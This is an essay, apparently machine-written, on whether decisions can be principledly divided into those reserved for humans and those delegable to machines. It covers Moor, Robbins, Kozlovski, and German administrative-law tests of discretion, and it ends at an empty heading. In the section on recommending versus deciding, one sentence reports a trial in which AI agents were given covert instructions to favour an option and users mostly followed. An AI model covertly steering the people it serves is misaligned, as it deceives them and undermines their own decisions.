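# Is there a principled line between decisions reserved for humans and decisions machines may take?

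## The question and three ways a criterion can fail

A reserved decision is one that some rule requires a human to take, however capable machines are. A delegable decision is one that a machine may take without a human deciding the individual case. Legislators, international bodies and philosophers have tried to say which decisions belong in each category, largely in response to software that assesses loan applicants, ranks job candidates, advises judges and proposes medical treatment. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics calls for "final human determination" where a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life and death are at issue. *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act (2024), an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, allows AI tools to support judges but keeps the final decision with a human. *The right to human decision*, a survey of such proposals, reports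 that the African Union, Canada, China and the United States have also endorsed some right to a human decision.

Each of these texts draws a line between decisions reserved for humans and decisions machines may take. The line is principled if the decisions on the human side share a feature, called a criterion, that explains why a human should take them. Critics reply that every proposed criterion picks out the wrong decisions or comes in degrees, so the line could just as well be drawn elsewhere.

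### Reserving a decision and demanding a good one

A hospital could let software choose chemotherapy drugs once it has matched the hospital's oncologists in a trial, or it could require an oncologist to choose. The second rule is a reservation, because it keeps the choice with a human however good the software becomes. Rules about accuracy and testing are like the first, and people often confuse them with reservations. One paragraph of the UNESCO text contains both a demand for quality, that an AI method should have "rigorous scientific foundations", and a reservation, that humans should have the final word on irreversible matters.

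The difference matters most where the machine is better. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research indicating that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions and that AI systems can out-diagnose many doctors. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human selection, which found far fewer defective pipes.

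Huq, a law professor, considered four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to reason about individuals, and harm that spills over onto others. He concluded that none of them justifies the right in general. He would replace it with a court-enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his advice as a call for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. This is again a demand for quality, so anyone who still wants to reserve a decision for humans has to explain what goes wrong when a machine decides it well.

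### Five criteria

Defenders of reserved decisions mostly appeal to one of five features.

- Stakes: the more people stand to lose, the more they want somebody answerable to have looked at their case.
- Irreversibility: if nobody can undo an error afterwards, all the care has to come beforehand.
- Value-ladenness: a value-laden decision turns on what is good, fair or important as well as on facts, and no quantity of data about the past seems able to settle that part.
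- Life and death: the loss is total, and most people think that somebody should have to answer for it.
- Dignity: a person deserves a judge who can grasp what the judgement means to them.

Some papers combine several of these. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), for example, includes irreversible consequences and contextual moral judgement in its list of governing decisions.

The concern about dignity is the one least tied to machine error. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that outsourcing high-stakes decisions risks degrading human dignity even if the AI system consistently reaches the conclusions that human experts would have reached. Susienka has in mind judges, doctors and citizens, who already owe something to the people they decide about, and holds that handing over the decision degrades both. A Council of Europe primer, *Artificial intelligence, human rights,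 democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), makes the same concern a rule that states should reserve for humans any task that would risk violating human dignity if a machine carried it out.

### The critics' argument

The critics' arguments against each criterion have the same structure, and a little notation makes it easier to see where a defender can object.

1. A criterion *C* picks out a set of decisions. Call that set *R*, for reserved.
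2. There is also a set *J* of decisions that ought to be reserved, because there is good reason for a human to take each of them.
3. *C* is over-inclusive if *R* contains something outside *J*.
4. *C* is under-inclusive if *J* contains something outside *R*.
5. *C* is a matter of degree if decisions have more or less of the feature, so that somebody must choose a cut-off *t* and reserve only the decisions that score *t* or higher. The cut-off is in trouble if nothing favours *t* over a value just above or just below it.
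6. A criterion that fails in any of these ways does not explain why humans should take exactly the decisions in *R*.

A criterion escapes steps 3 and 4 only if *R* and *J* are the same set. The terms "over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive" come from legal theory. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) illustrates them with a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, which is over-inclusive because it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog and under-inclusive because it lets in bears and pigs.

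Suppose somebody proposes "high stakes" as the criterion and tries it on four hypothetical decisions: the paint colour for a school, a parking fine, a mortgage refusal, and a hospital's choice of chemotherapy for a patient. The table ranks the decisions by how much the people affected stand to lose, and its last column gives the *J* a critic might hold.

| Decision | Stakes | Reserved under "high stakes"? | In the critic's *J*? |
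|---|---|---|---|
| Paint for a school | Lowest | No | Yes |
| Parking fine | Low | No | No |
| Mortgage refusal | High | Yes | No |
| Choice of chemotherapy | Highest | Yes | Yes |

The critic leaves the mortgage refusal out of *J* because the lender has fixed limits on income and debt, which software can apply as well as a clerk can, and more consistently. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) rejects the stakes criterion on similar grounds, since people already let AI systems trade stocks, drive cars and determine who is eligible for a bank loan.

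Kozlovski's proposal gives a reason to reserve the choice of paint for humans. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he holds that two options can be unequal even though neither is better. Someone torn between life as a musician and life as an accountant may stay torn if the accountant's salary rises by $500 a year, even though the raise would have decided the matter if the two lives had been equally good. In such a case there is no right answer for a machine to find, and people decide by committing to one kind of life. Kozlovski extends the point to companies and societies. A school choosing between a cheerful colour and a calm one might be in the same position on a smaller scale.

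On these assumptions the stakes criterion is over-inclusive, because it reserves the mortgage refusal, and under-inclusive, because it does not reserve the paint. Moving the cut-off does not help, because a cut-off low enough to reserve the paint reserves all four decisions, and raising it enough to release the mortgage refusal still leaves the paint unreserved. In general, a cut-off avoids both failures only if every decision in *J* scores higher than every decision outside it.

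The problem of degree arises even when a criterion ranks decisions correctly. Suppose a human must decide any refusal of a loan of €50,000 or more. An applicant refused €50,000 then gets a human decision, while one refused €49,900 gets a decision by software, though the €100 gap doesn't explain the difference in treatment. Criminal law has the same difficulty. Jurors must separate the ordinary recklessness of manslaughter from the extreme recklessness of murder, and *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber) argues that legal actors set such cut-offs with little or none of the information they would need to place them well. How much a badly placed cut-off matters depends on how much the outcome changes there. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) contrasts laws that flip from one outcome to another with laws under which a small change in the input makes a small change in the result. A bank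 could likewise give applications more human attention as the loan amount rises.

### Two ways to be arbitrary

Critics who call a line arbitrary may mean that its point is arbitrary, because the cut-off could as well have been slightly higher or lower, or that its dimension is arbitrary, because the feature it uses has no bearing on whether a human should decide. Schauer's example of a minimum driving age of sixteen has an arbitrary point, since nobody can say why sixteen is better than fifteen years and eleven months. Its dimension is not arbitrary, because age does bear on how responsibly people drive. A law that barred people born on a Tuesday from driving would have an arbitrary dimension, even though its cut-off would be perfectly sharp.

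The €50,000 threshold is open only to the milder charge, since the size of a loan does affect how much a refusal hurts. That charge also has a quick reply, that day and night still differ even though dusk falls between them. An arbitrary dimension is a more serious fault, and Kozlovski finds it in the suggestion that people should keep their personal decisions and delegate impersonal ones. He argues that if a machine really could identify the ideal job for someone, it would be absurd for that person to ignore the answer merely because the question is personal. He objects to using the personal as a criterion at all, wherever its boundary is drawn.

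### Where the critics get their *J*

The argument depends mostly on the last column of the table, which a defender of the stakes criterion may reject. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) names credit approval and healthcare among the high-stakes domains that society should not leave entirely to automated systems. On that view, the mortgage refusal belongs in *J*. The defender can also remove the paint colour from *J*. A school that lets software pick the colour wrongs nobody, and even if most schools would rather pick it themselves, that preference does not create a duty to do so. With these two changes, *J* and *R* coincide and neither charge applies.

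The critic therefore needs reasons for a particular *J*. Existing practice is a weak reason. Banks already let software judge loan applications, but that does not show that they should, and a defender of reserved decisions may be objecting to exactly that practice. Schauer's account of rules offers a firmer basis, because he measures a rule against its background justification. The driving age exists so that only responsible people drive, and it is over- and under-inclusive relative to the set of responsible people. To apply this method to reserved decisions, the critic must first say what reserving them is for. If the purpose is to prevent errors, *J* contains the decisions that humans make better, and it shrinks as machines improve. If the purpose is the one Susienka gives, *J* stays the same as machines improve. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the mortgage software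 and still disagree about whether a rule that reserves mortgage refusals for humans reaches too far.

The defender also can't define *J* as whatever the criterion picks out, because that would rule out counterexamples without giving any reason for the criterion.

### Deciding, recommending and setting the rule

A bank's board sets a rule that no customer may borrow more than four and a half times their annual income. Software checks an application against the limit and recommends refusing it. A loan officer reads the file and refuses the loan. The board has set the rule, the software has recommended and the officer has decided. If the bank dismisses the officer and lets the software's recommendation take effect, the software decides, even though the board's rule has not changed.

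Humans nearly always set the rule, or something like it. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene wondered what decision an AI system could make that a human had not in some sense delegated to it. The person who operates a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has agreed to let the machine choose. In Greene's view, people want to be the ones who decide which decisions machines make. UNESCO also reserves that choice for humans, who may rely on AI systems for efficacy but keep the decision to cede control.

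Huq raises the objection of arbitrary dimension against the law. Engineers choose a model's architecture, select and label its training data and adjust it based on the results. If all of that counted as human involvement, no decision would be solely automated, meaning made without human involvement that could change the result. He infers that a right to a human decision must be a right to human judgement after the system has classified a particular person. He then asks why the timing should matter, and warns that without an answer the right comes down to "something like an aesthetic preference". One possible answer is that whoever set the rule knew nothing about the person being judged.

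How useful that answer is depends on the kind of rule. Schauer imagines a police officer who may ticket all drivers above 55 miles per hour, and only those. She cannot decide what speed is unlawful or whom to excuse. She is applying a bright-line rule, which only requires checking a simple fact. If her orders were to "ensure safe driving", she would be applying a standard, which requires weighing the circumstances of each case. A camera that replaced her would take over very little judgement under the first instruction, but under the second it would have to decide what counts as safe.

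Recommending is harder to separate from deciding. Participants in a user study, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), judged how much work an AI should carry out separately from where authority over consequential decisions should stay. In practice, however, a recommendation can largely determine the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone does not show how many would have chosen the same option unprompted, but it is high enough to make a human signature poor evidence of a human decision. In its guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission treats software as high-risk if it uses similar past cases to draft suggestions for a final ruling, because its combined outputs may materially influence the outcome.

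The legal proposals also differ in how much they reserve for humans. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. Only exclusion fully reserves a decision for humans. Under a right to contest, for example, the bank's software may refuse every mortgage application, and a human has to review only those whose applicants object.

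## Moor's and Robbins's proposals to keep value judgements human

One old proposal is to exclude machines from any decision that needs human judgement. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued for this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted that a computer could rule on court cases or make psychiatric assessments, and might sometimes get them right, but objected that it would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw computers as outsiders to human affairs, much as a person can be an outsider to a foreign culture. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on emotion as well as calculation.

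Better software would not meet Weizenbaum's objection, because he had already allowed that computers might give correct answers. But it covers whole professions, and a judge's work includes routine tasks such as checking whether someone filed an appeal on time. Later philosophers tried to say more exactly which part of the work should stay human.

### Moor on competence

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from far away may treat members of an isolated community better than anyone in it could, and a computer may make very good decisions about bacterial infections even though it can never catch one. Moor claimed only that an informed outsider need not decide badly, and he granted that there can be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to decide.

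Moor distinguished two senses of "making a decision" because some of his readers would have doubted that computers decide anything at all. In the narrow sense, it means just arriving at a selection, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, it includes the investigation and weighing that lead to the selection. His example of a computer deciding in the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula of board features, and adjusted the weights as it played. The program played poorly at first but eventually beat a champion.

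Moor also separated the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the power to, and the president still makes the decisions even though voters conferred that power. Joshua Greene asked what a machine could decide that a human had not in some sense delegated to it. The same reasoning answers his question, because a machine still makes the decision even if a human gave it the power to do so.

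Moor argues that how people can tell whether a computer decides well depends on whether the standards are clear or fuzzy. Under clear standards, people can classify every decision as correct or incorrect. A bettor's horses win or lose, for example, and if they keep winning, it hardly matters whether the bettor can explain the choices. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions can't be classified this way, so the justifications matter more. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can ask why a particular essay got a C.

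Moor classed the decisions of judges and psychiatrists as ones made under fuzzy standards, and argued that people could still assess a computer making them by examining its reasons. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, used more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor thought it conceivable that a computer would one day support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice. Weizenbaum would then have to say what was wrong with those grounds. Moor noted that Weizenbaum had never made clear whether the unacceptable "bases" were a computer's internal workings or the reasons it could offer.

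Moor thought the evidence available in 1979 left open whether computers would ever match human judgement, and he worried about people accepting "the computer says so" as a reason. In one of his examples, a company announces that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority.

### Three maxims and their counterexamples

Competence doesn't settle who should decide, so Moor tested three general rules for keeping decisions human and called all of them dubious.

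Moor thought that if a computer made certain medical decisions far better than doctors, the lives saved would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if the doctors wanted to keep those decisions. This counts against the rule that computers should never make decisions humans want to make. The rule still has some appeal, because people enjoy choosing and lose something when a machine takes over. For example, a computer that told someone which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion.

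He then considered a rule that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. He objected that factory work and long space voyages can be so dull or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers than to make people endure them.

The rule Moor found most reasonable was that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. As a counterexample, he supposed that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year, that computer drivers kill far fewer, and that the accident rate soars whenever a passenger overrides the computer. He concluded that there would then be a persuasive case for removing the override. He was writing long before anyone had crash data from driverless cars, so the figures were hypothetical. The example concerns only the passenger's override. Legislators could deny passengers any control over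 the steering and still keep the power to take the cars off the road, so the example does not refute a version of the rule that protects the legislators' override.

Moor's counterexamples all appeal to benefits such as lives saved or suffering avoided. He says he regards computer decision-making as a tool to use wherever it better serves human goals. Someone who agrees with Susienka that handing over certain decisions degrades people even when the results are good could accept all of Moor's suppositions and still keep a human in charge of the medical decisions.

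### The exception for basic goals

Moor allowed one exception, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be or how to rank them. He had in mind goals such as human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth.

1. Whether a computer should make a decision depends on how competent it is and on how far its decisions promote our goals.
2. Basic goals are the ultimate norms, so by definition there are no further goals by which to evaluate them.
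3. People want computers to work for human ends.
4. They should therefore forbid computers to change those ends, for example by promoting computer welfare at the expense of human welfare.

The second step cannot support the conclusion alone. If there is no further goal by which to judge a computer's choice of basic goals, there is none by which to judge a human's choice either. The third step has to supply the reason humans should choose, which is that the ends are theirs. Moor therefore bases his exception on ownership, while the rest of his paper is about competence. The exception would hold even if computers became better than people at every task.

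Moor expected the exception to matter little in practice, because people rarely change their basic goals. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that it is impossible to keep computers from choosing values, because of the nature of values and how closely they are intertwined with computer decision-making.

Moor's driving example can illustrate the difficulty. Passing a school at 20 miles per hour instead of 30 makes children safer but lengthens the passengers' trip. Any speed the software selects involves weighing safety against travel time. Since Moor reserves both goals and their ranking for humans, his exception seems to cover the choice of speed, even though he wanted computers to be free to drive.

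Moor's best reply is that applying a priority differs from setting one. Samuel's program revised the weights it gave to features of the board, but never the aim of winning. Similarly, a transport authority could decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth and leave the car to work out its speed. This reply is convincing when somebody has set the trade-off, but software trained on recordings of human drivers may acquire one that nobody chose. Engineers could still measure that trade-off afterwards and ask the authority to accept or correct it, so people would again decide the priority. Moor's exception would then require people to inspect the values built into software, but would exclude machines from very few individual decisions.

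### Robbins on evaluative outputs

Scott Robbins, a philosopher who worked at Delft University of Technology, would exclude machines from far more decisions than Moor would. He starts from meaningful human control, the idea that a person should control a machine in more than name. Discussions of this idea usually focus on what the machine or its operator must be like. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) instead asks which outputs people should delegate at all, and sorts outputs into three types.

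- A descriptive output reports what is there, such as a man, a black bag or an indoor setting.
- A thick evaluative output describes and evaluates at once. "Suspicious" might describe a solitary person loitering in a ski mask and biting his nails, and it also marks him as bad.
- A thin evaluative output, such as "bad", evaluates while saying almost nothing about what the man is like.

Robbins would restrict machines to descriptive outputs. The software should report that a man is alone and loitering, and a human should decide whether those facts make him suspicious. A machine that labels him suspicious also determines which facts justify the label, often in a way nobody can inspect. Robbins describes residents of a white neighbourhood who keep calling the police about a "suspicious" person. If their only reason for the label is that the person is black, they have done unjustified harm and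 should be held accountable.

Robbins gives four reasons for the restriction in a later article, *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025).

- Nobody can say how effective an evaluating machine is.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
- A machine that evaluates would be in a position to change people's values.
- People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and contemporary AI cannot provide them.

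The division has some popular support. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people generally accept AI more readily for calculation, optimisation and prediction than for healthcare, criminal justice or moral evaluation. It also reports that these attitudes change with how the system is presented, so they are weak evidence about where the line ought to be.

### Whether "dangerous" and "qualified" describe anything

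Robbins classes "dangerous" as thick, which seems right, since calling a man dangerous is partly saying that others should beware of him. But a machine could produce a series of outputs about a prisoner due for release.

1. He has two convictions for assault.
2. Of past prisoners with similar records, 30% committed another assault within two years.
3. His own chance of doing so is 30%.
4. He is dangerous.

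The first two are descriptive, and most people would say the third is too, since it is a prediction that will turn out to be true or false. The fourth adds that a 30% chance is high enough to count and that assault is the right harm to count. Robbins's line can therefore fall between the third and the fourth. But whoever designed the software chose to predict assault and ignore drunk driving, and so made a value judgement before the software produced any output.

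"Qualified" similarly has two senses. It can mean that a nurse holds the licence the hospital requires, which a clerk could check, or that she would do the job well. In the second sense it resembles "intelligent". *Making Intelligence* (2022) treats intelligence as a thick concept, because to call people intelligent is to praise them while purporting to describe their abilities, and it treats health the same way. If health is thick, a program that reports a patient as healthy is making a value judgement. Robbins could respond that the program should report only blood pressure and test results and let a doctor decide whether the patient is healthy, but his restriction would then apply to much of ordinary medicine.

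Even "loitering", his example of a descriptive output, may not be purely descriptive. A man standing on a corner may be loitering if he has no good reason to be there, but not if he is waiting for a bus. To apply the word, the software has to distinguish good reasons for standing on a corner from bad ones.

Robbins's best answer is his suggestion that machines should make descriptive decisions that people can verify if needed. Anyone can check the label "black bag" against the photograph. If the police define loitering as staying within ten metres of a spot for twenty minutes, an officer can check the footage to see whether someone did so. Such checks don't make the definition neutral, but they leave it with people who can defend or change it.

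The unrestricted proposal would bar machines from filtering junk mail, because "junk" is an evaluative label, yet hardly anyone thinks a human should sort the messages. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) suggested a narrower version, which keeps from machines only evaluative outputs with "morally significant consequences", such as those that lead to surveillance, detention or killing. This version allows the junk filter, but it adds a second criterion close to the stakes criterion, and so raises the question of how significant the consequences must be.

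Robbins's criterion can also fail to reserve decisions that people have reason to leave to humans. Suppose a welfare office stops payments to anyone who spends more than thirty days abroad, and software checks the border records and applies the rule. The software's output, "thirty-one days abroad", is descriptive. If the claimant was unconscious in a foreign hospital, many people would want a human to look at the case before the payments stopped. The criterion does not require this, since the office made the evaluative decision when it wrote the rule.

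### Robbins's reasons against Moor's tests

Moor had already answered the claim that nobody can measure how well a machine makes value judgements. Where standards are fuzzy, he would look at the reasons the machine gives, or at whether experts accept its advice, as they did with MYCIN. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that language models can often use evaluative adjectives in the appropriate contexts, so a tester could also compare a model's use of "cruel" with that of human speakers.

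Agreement with people is a limited kind of success, though, because software that perfectly matched the white neighbourhood's use of "suspicious" would reproduce the neighbourhood's prejudice. A critic of the software would have to ask what considerations lay behind each label, so Robbins's point about effectiveness depends on his claim that contemporary AI cannot supply its considerations.

A language model can now write a page of reasons for a grade, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Moor would mostly set this problem aside, because he thought good enough performance, including good justifications, was sufficient evidence of competence, and people rarely know how other people's minds work either. Robbins asks for the considerations the machine actually used. His position is stronger where a stated reason can conceal the real one. A rejected applicant who is told her experience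 was too narrow has a complaint if the software marked her down for being a woman. Robbins cites a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after it showed bias against women. But human managers also give reasons that conceal their motives, so the complaint supports checking patterns of decisions, whoever makes them, at least as much as it supports leaving the decisions to humans.

In his thesis, Robbins gives a further argument against relying on a machine's explanations. A person who checks whether an explanation is acceptable must already know what a good one looks like. Anyone who knows that, he argues, could write the criteria into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This conclusion is hasty, because recognising a good reason is often easier than listing good reasons in advance. A teacher may find an essay's argument convincing even though they could not have written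 it into the marking scheme beforehand.

Robbins's claim about moral agency does not depend on how good the machine's reasons are. Moor agreed that computers are not morally responsible, but he concluded that, because nobody can sue a computer, the people who use one have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent it is and why it should decide at all. On this view, it is enough that the people who deploy the computer are moral agents. Robbins could reply that an executive who approved a hiring program two years ago had no opinion about the woman it rejected today, and therefore cannot answer for the judgement that she was unsuitable.

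The agency claim may also exclude machines from more than value judgements. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action, and that giving and evaluating reasons in discourse therefore requires moral agency. If they are right, a machine that lacks agency cannot, strictly speaking, assert even that a photograph shows a black bag, and agency no longer separates descriptive outputs from evaluative ones. Scholars also disagree about whether machines should have moral abilities. Robbins's thesis rejects the usual reasons for building machines with ethical reasoning, while Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly.

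The remaining worry is that machines will change people's values, which does not depend on machines evaluating badly. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reviews studies that found systematic political and moral leanings in widely used models, and controlled trials in which language models were at least as persuasive as humans. People who take a model's output for neutral information may adopt the values it reflects without noticing. This is good evidence that the effect Robbins fears is possible, but weaker support for his remedy, because the danger is greatest when an output looks descriptive. A summary of a planning dispute that mentions traffic but not rents can influence a councillor without using any evaluative words. The review adds that delegation can also widen access to expertise and improve poor decisions, so it has to be compared with how people decide now.

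### Reserving only the hard choices

Kozlovski's proposal covers a smaller part of the evaluative domain. He reserves for humans the choices in which neither option is better overall but the two are not equal either. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", and his example was the musician and the accountant. He objects to the trichotomy thesis, which says that any option must be better than, worse than or equal to any other. The thesis holds for weights on a scale, but he denies that it holds where several values are involved and no common scale measures them.

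A person choosing between equal options might as well flip a coin, but when options are on a par, Kozlovski asks the person to commit to one, which creates a new reason for choosing it. He compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the right answer, and people making hard choices to authors. An algorithm could easily select one of the options, but he thinks the person would then give up some of the power to shape who they are.

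This protects the proposal from two of Moor's counterexamples. His medical and driving cases depend on a machine making better decisions than a human, and no machine can do that where the options are on a par. Keeping the choice human therefore doesn't make the result worse, though it may take longer.

Hard choices are difficult to recognise. In Kozlovski's example, the sign of a hard choice was that a small raise for the accountant did not settle it. But someone who doesn't know which life would suit them better would also stay undecided after the raise. A patient torn between two treatments might be facing a hard choice, or might lack evidence that a machine could supply. If people mistake ignorance for parity, they will keep decisions for themselves that have a right answer, and sometimes get them wrong. Kozlovski could let the machine first supply all the evidence it has, then reserve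 any remaining choice for the person.

His public examples divide more neatly than a career choice into a rule and its application. A hospital with too few beds may have to choose between treating the worst-off patients and treating those who would benefit most. If the hospital's board commits itself to one policy, software can apply it to every patient who arrives. The board has still set the priority between goals itself, much as Moor's exception requires. A career choice is harder to divide this way because the person usually makes it for only one life.

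### How much each proposal reserves

The proposals differ greatly in scope. The table applies them to some of the decisions discussed so far, assuming the machine is competent.

| Decision | Moor | *What machines shouldn’t do* | Kozlovski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a mortgage under fixed income and debt limits | Delegable | Delegable, since checking the limits is descriptive | Delegable |
| Rating a nurse as likely to do the job well | Delegable | Reserved | Delegable, unless two candidates are on a par |
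| Choosing an antibiotic | Delegable | Reserved, though a machine may identify the bacteria | Delegable, unless two drugs are on a par |
| Choosing a school's paint for its looks | Delegable, if the school does not mind losing the choice | Reserved | Reserved if the colours are on a par |
| Ranking freedom against long life as an aim of society | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved if the two are on a par |

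Moor's proposal reserves so little for humans that almost any existing or planned use of AI would satisfy it, unless Johnson is right that values cannot be separated from ordinary decisions. Robbins's proposal reserves decisions about antibiotics for humans, even though a better machine would save lives, and this is the strongest objection to it. He can reply that doctors still benefit from the machine's findings and lose only its verdict. That reply works where a doctor has time to think about each case, but Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that people are often expected to supervise systems whose pace and scale far exceed human capabilities. A guard who receives a thousand reports of loitering in a day will probably end up treating "loitering" as "suspicious".

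*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) suggests a position between Moor's and Robbins's. It distinguishes between predicting what will happen, evaluating something against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising action on those grounds. Software can determine that a proposal meets a rubric, but this does not show that the rubric captures what the organisation ought to care about. In hiring, this distinction would let software score candidates, which Robbins forbids. People would remain responsible for the rubric and watch for anything it leaves out, which is more than Moor asks of them in everyday decisions.

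How much evaluation this leaves to humans depends on the rubric. A rubric that gives one point for a nursing licence and one for each year on a ward leaves the software nothing to evaluate. But if the rubric gives ten points for compassion, the software has to determine what counts as compassion in a job application, so the hospital has delegated most of the judgement even though it still sets the rubric.

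## German administrative law and the test of discretion

Under German law, whether a machine may take an official decision depends partly on how much judgment the decision requires. The Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz) governs administrative acts, which are an authority's binding rulings on individual cases, such as a building permit or an order to close a shop. Since January 2017, section 35a has let an authority leave such a ruling entirely to a machine on two conditions. According to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit it, and there must be neither discretion (Ermessen) nor a margin of appreciation (Beurteilungsspielraum).

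Germany's household fee for public broadcasting meets both conditions. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, published on the Bavarian state's law portal, Gesetze Bayern, lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices fully automatically and repeats the second condition word for word.

Authorities used computers long before 2017, so the word "entirely" matters. Ludwigs and Velling (2023) explain in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that under partial automation, an official establishes the facts and a machine applies the rule to them. Under full automation, the machine also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. A decision still counts as fully automated if an official corrects an address along the way, but not if the official alters the substance of the ruling.

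### Discretion and the margin of appreciation

Discretion concerns what an authority does once a case meets the legal conditions. German statutes usually signal it with the word "may" (kann). If someone builds a house without permission, for example, the building authority may order its demolition or tolerate it. Where the statute uses "must", lawyers call the decision bound. A tax office, for example, must charge the tax that the law sets.

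A margin of appreciation concerns the statutory conditions themselves. These often contain terms that call for evaluation, and for a few such terms the courts accept the authority's evaluation as final. The usual example is the marking of state examinations. A court will check that the examiners followed the procedure, got the facts right and ignored irrelevant considerations, but will not decide for itself whether an essay deserved seven points or nine.

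Together the two terms express the criterion of value judgement as legal categories. A German lawyer asks how much the statute leaves the authority to settle, whereas Robbins would have to check whether each word a machine puts out is evaluative.

### Why lawmakers chose this test

German lawyers began arguing in the 1950s about whether a machine could issue an administrative act at all. Critics held that a sovereign measure requires an act of human will. Ludwigs and Velling accept the reply that officials supply that will when they decide to hand a procedure over to a machine, and they note that a higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia reached the same conclusion in 2021.

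In May 2016 the finance committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, proposed section 35a, partly to remove any doubt that fully automated acts exist. The committee justified the section's limit on such acts by saying that exercising discretion and assessing the facts of an individual case both require an act of human will.

These two positions are hard to combine. If the decision to automate supplies the will behind a tax bill, a ministry that programmed a demolition policy could say the same of every demolition order. The best answer is that a bound decision leaves nothing to will in the individual case, whereas discretion requires someone to weigh the particular owner's circumstances, which the people who wrote the policy did not know.

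The other condition is that a legal provision must permit automation. Ludwigs and Velling explain that this lets the legislature, not the authority, choose which procedures are suitable. The condition has nothing to do with human will. Once an authority has automated a procedure, programmers have to build every change in the law into the software, which may take a long time, so legislators should choose where they are willing to accept the delay.

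### A different test for taxes and benefits

The 2016 reform set a different test, which does not mention discretion, for tax and social benefits, two of the largest fields of administration. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, lets tax offices assess tax by machine alone "insofar as there is no reason" for an official to handle the individual case. Section 31a of Social Code Book X sets the same test for social benefits, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024).

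The two tests differ partly in when they apply. Under section 35a, a lawyer can tell from the statute whether a whole class of decisions may be automated. The "no reason" test applies to each case as it comes in, so two taxpayers with the same income may be treated differently because one has an unusual claim. Taxpayers can also supply a reason themselves, in a field on the return for anything they think an official should look at.

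The tests also differ in who decides whether to automate. Section 35a lets an authority automate only if a further provision permits it, whereas sections 155(4) and 31a give that permission themselves. Guckelberger notes that under these two sections the administration decides at its own discretion whether to automate fully.

History explains much of this. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, writes that tax law drove the reform and the tax administration was its pioneer. The government's draft of December 2015 contained only the tax provision, and the finance committee added the other two five months later. The phrase "no reason" also fits an older line of tax cases. A written statement to the Bundestag on the reform bill notes that, under Federal Fiscal Court case law since the 1950s, tax offices need not investigate a return further unless doubts arise. A machine that accepts an unremarkable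 return therefore does roughly what the courts had already allowed officials to do.

Part of the difference has a better justification than history. Tax offices and benefit agencies handle enormous numbers of similar cases, and Guckelberger reports the view that their fields suit automation especially well. The Administrative Procedure Act covers everything from fishing permits to factories, so a single permission could not sensibly allow automation in all of these areas. This explains why section 35a requires a further provision. It doesn't explain the ban on automating discretion, because if discretion requires human will, it does so in a tax office too. Defenders could resolve this inconsistency by arguing that any need for discretion is a reason to involve an official.

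A weakness of the "no reason" test is that somebody has to notice when there is a reason. Tax offices use risk-management software to select returns for an official to review. The law also requires them to pick some at random, but for most returns the software determines whether a human looks. UNESCO wanted humans to decide when to cede control, but here software makes part of that decision.

### Two refusals

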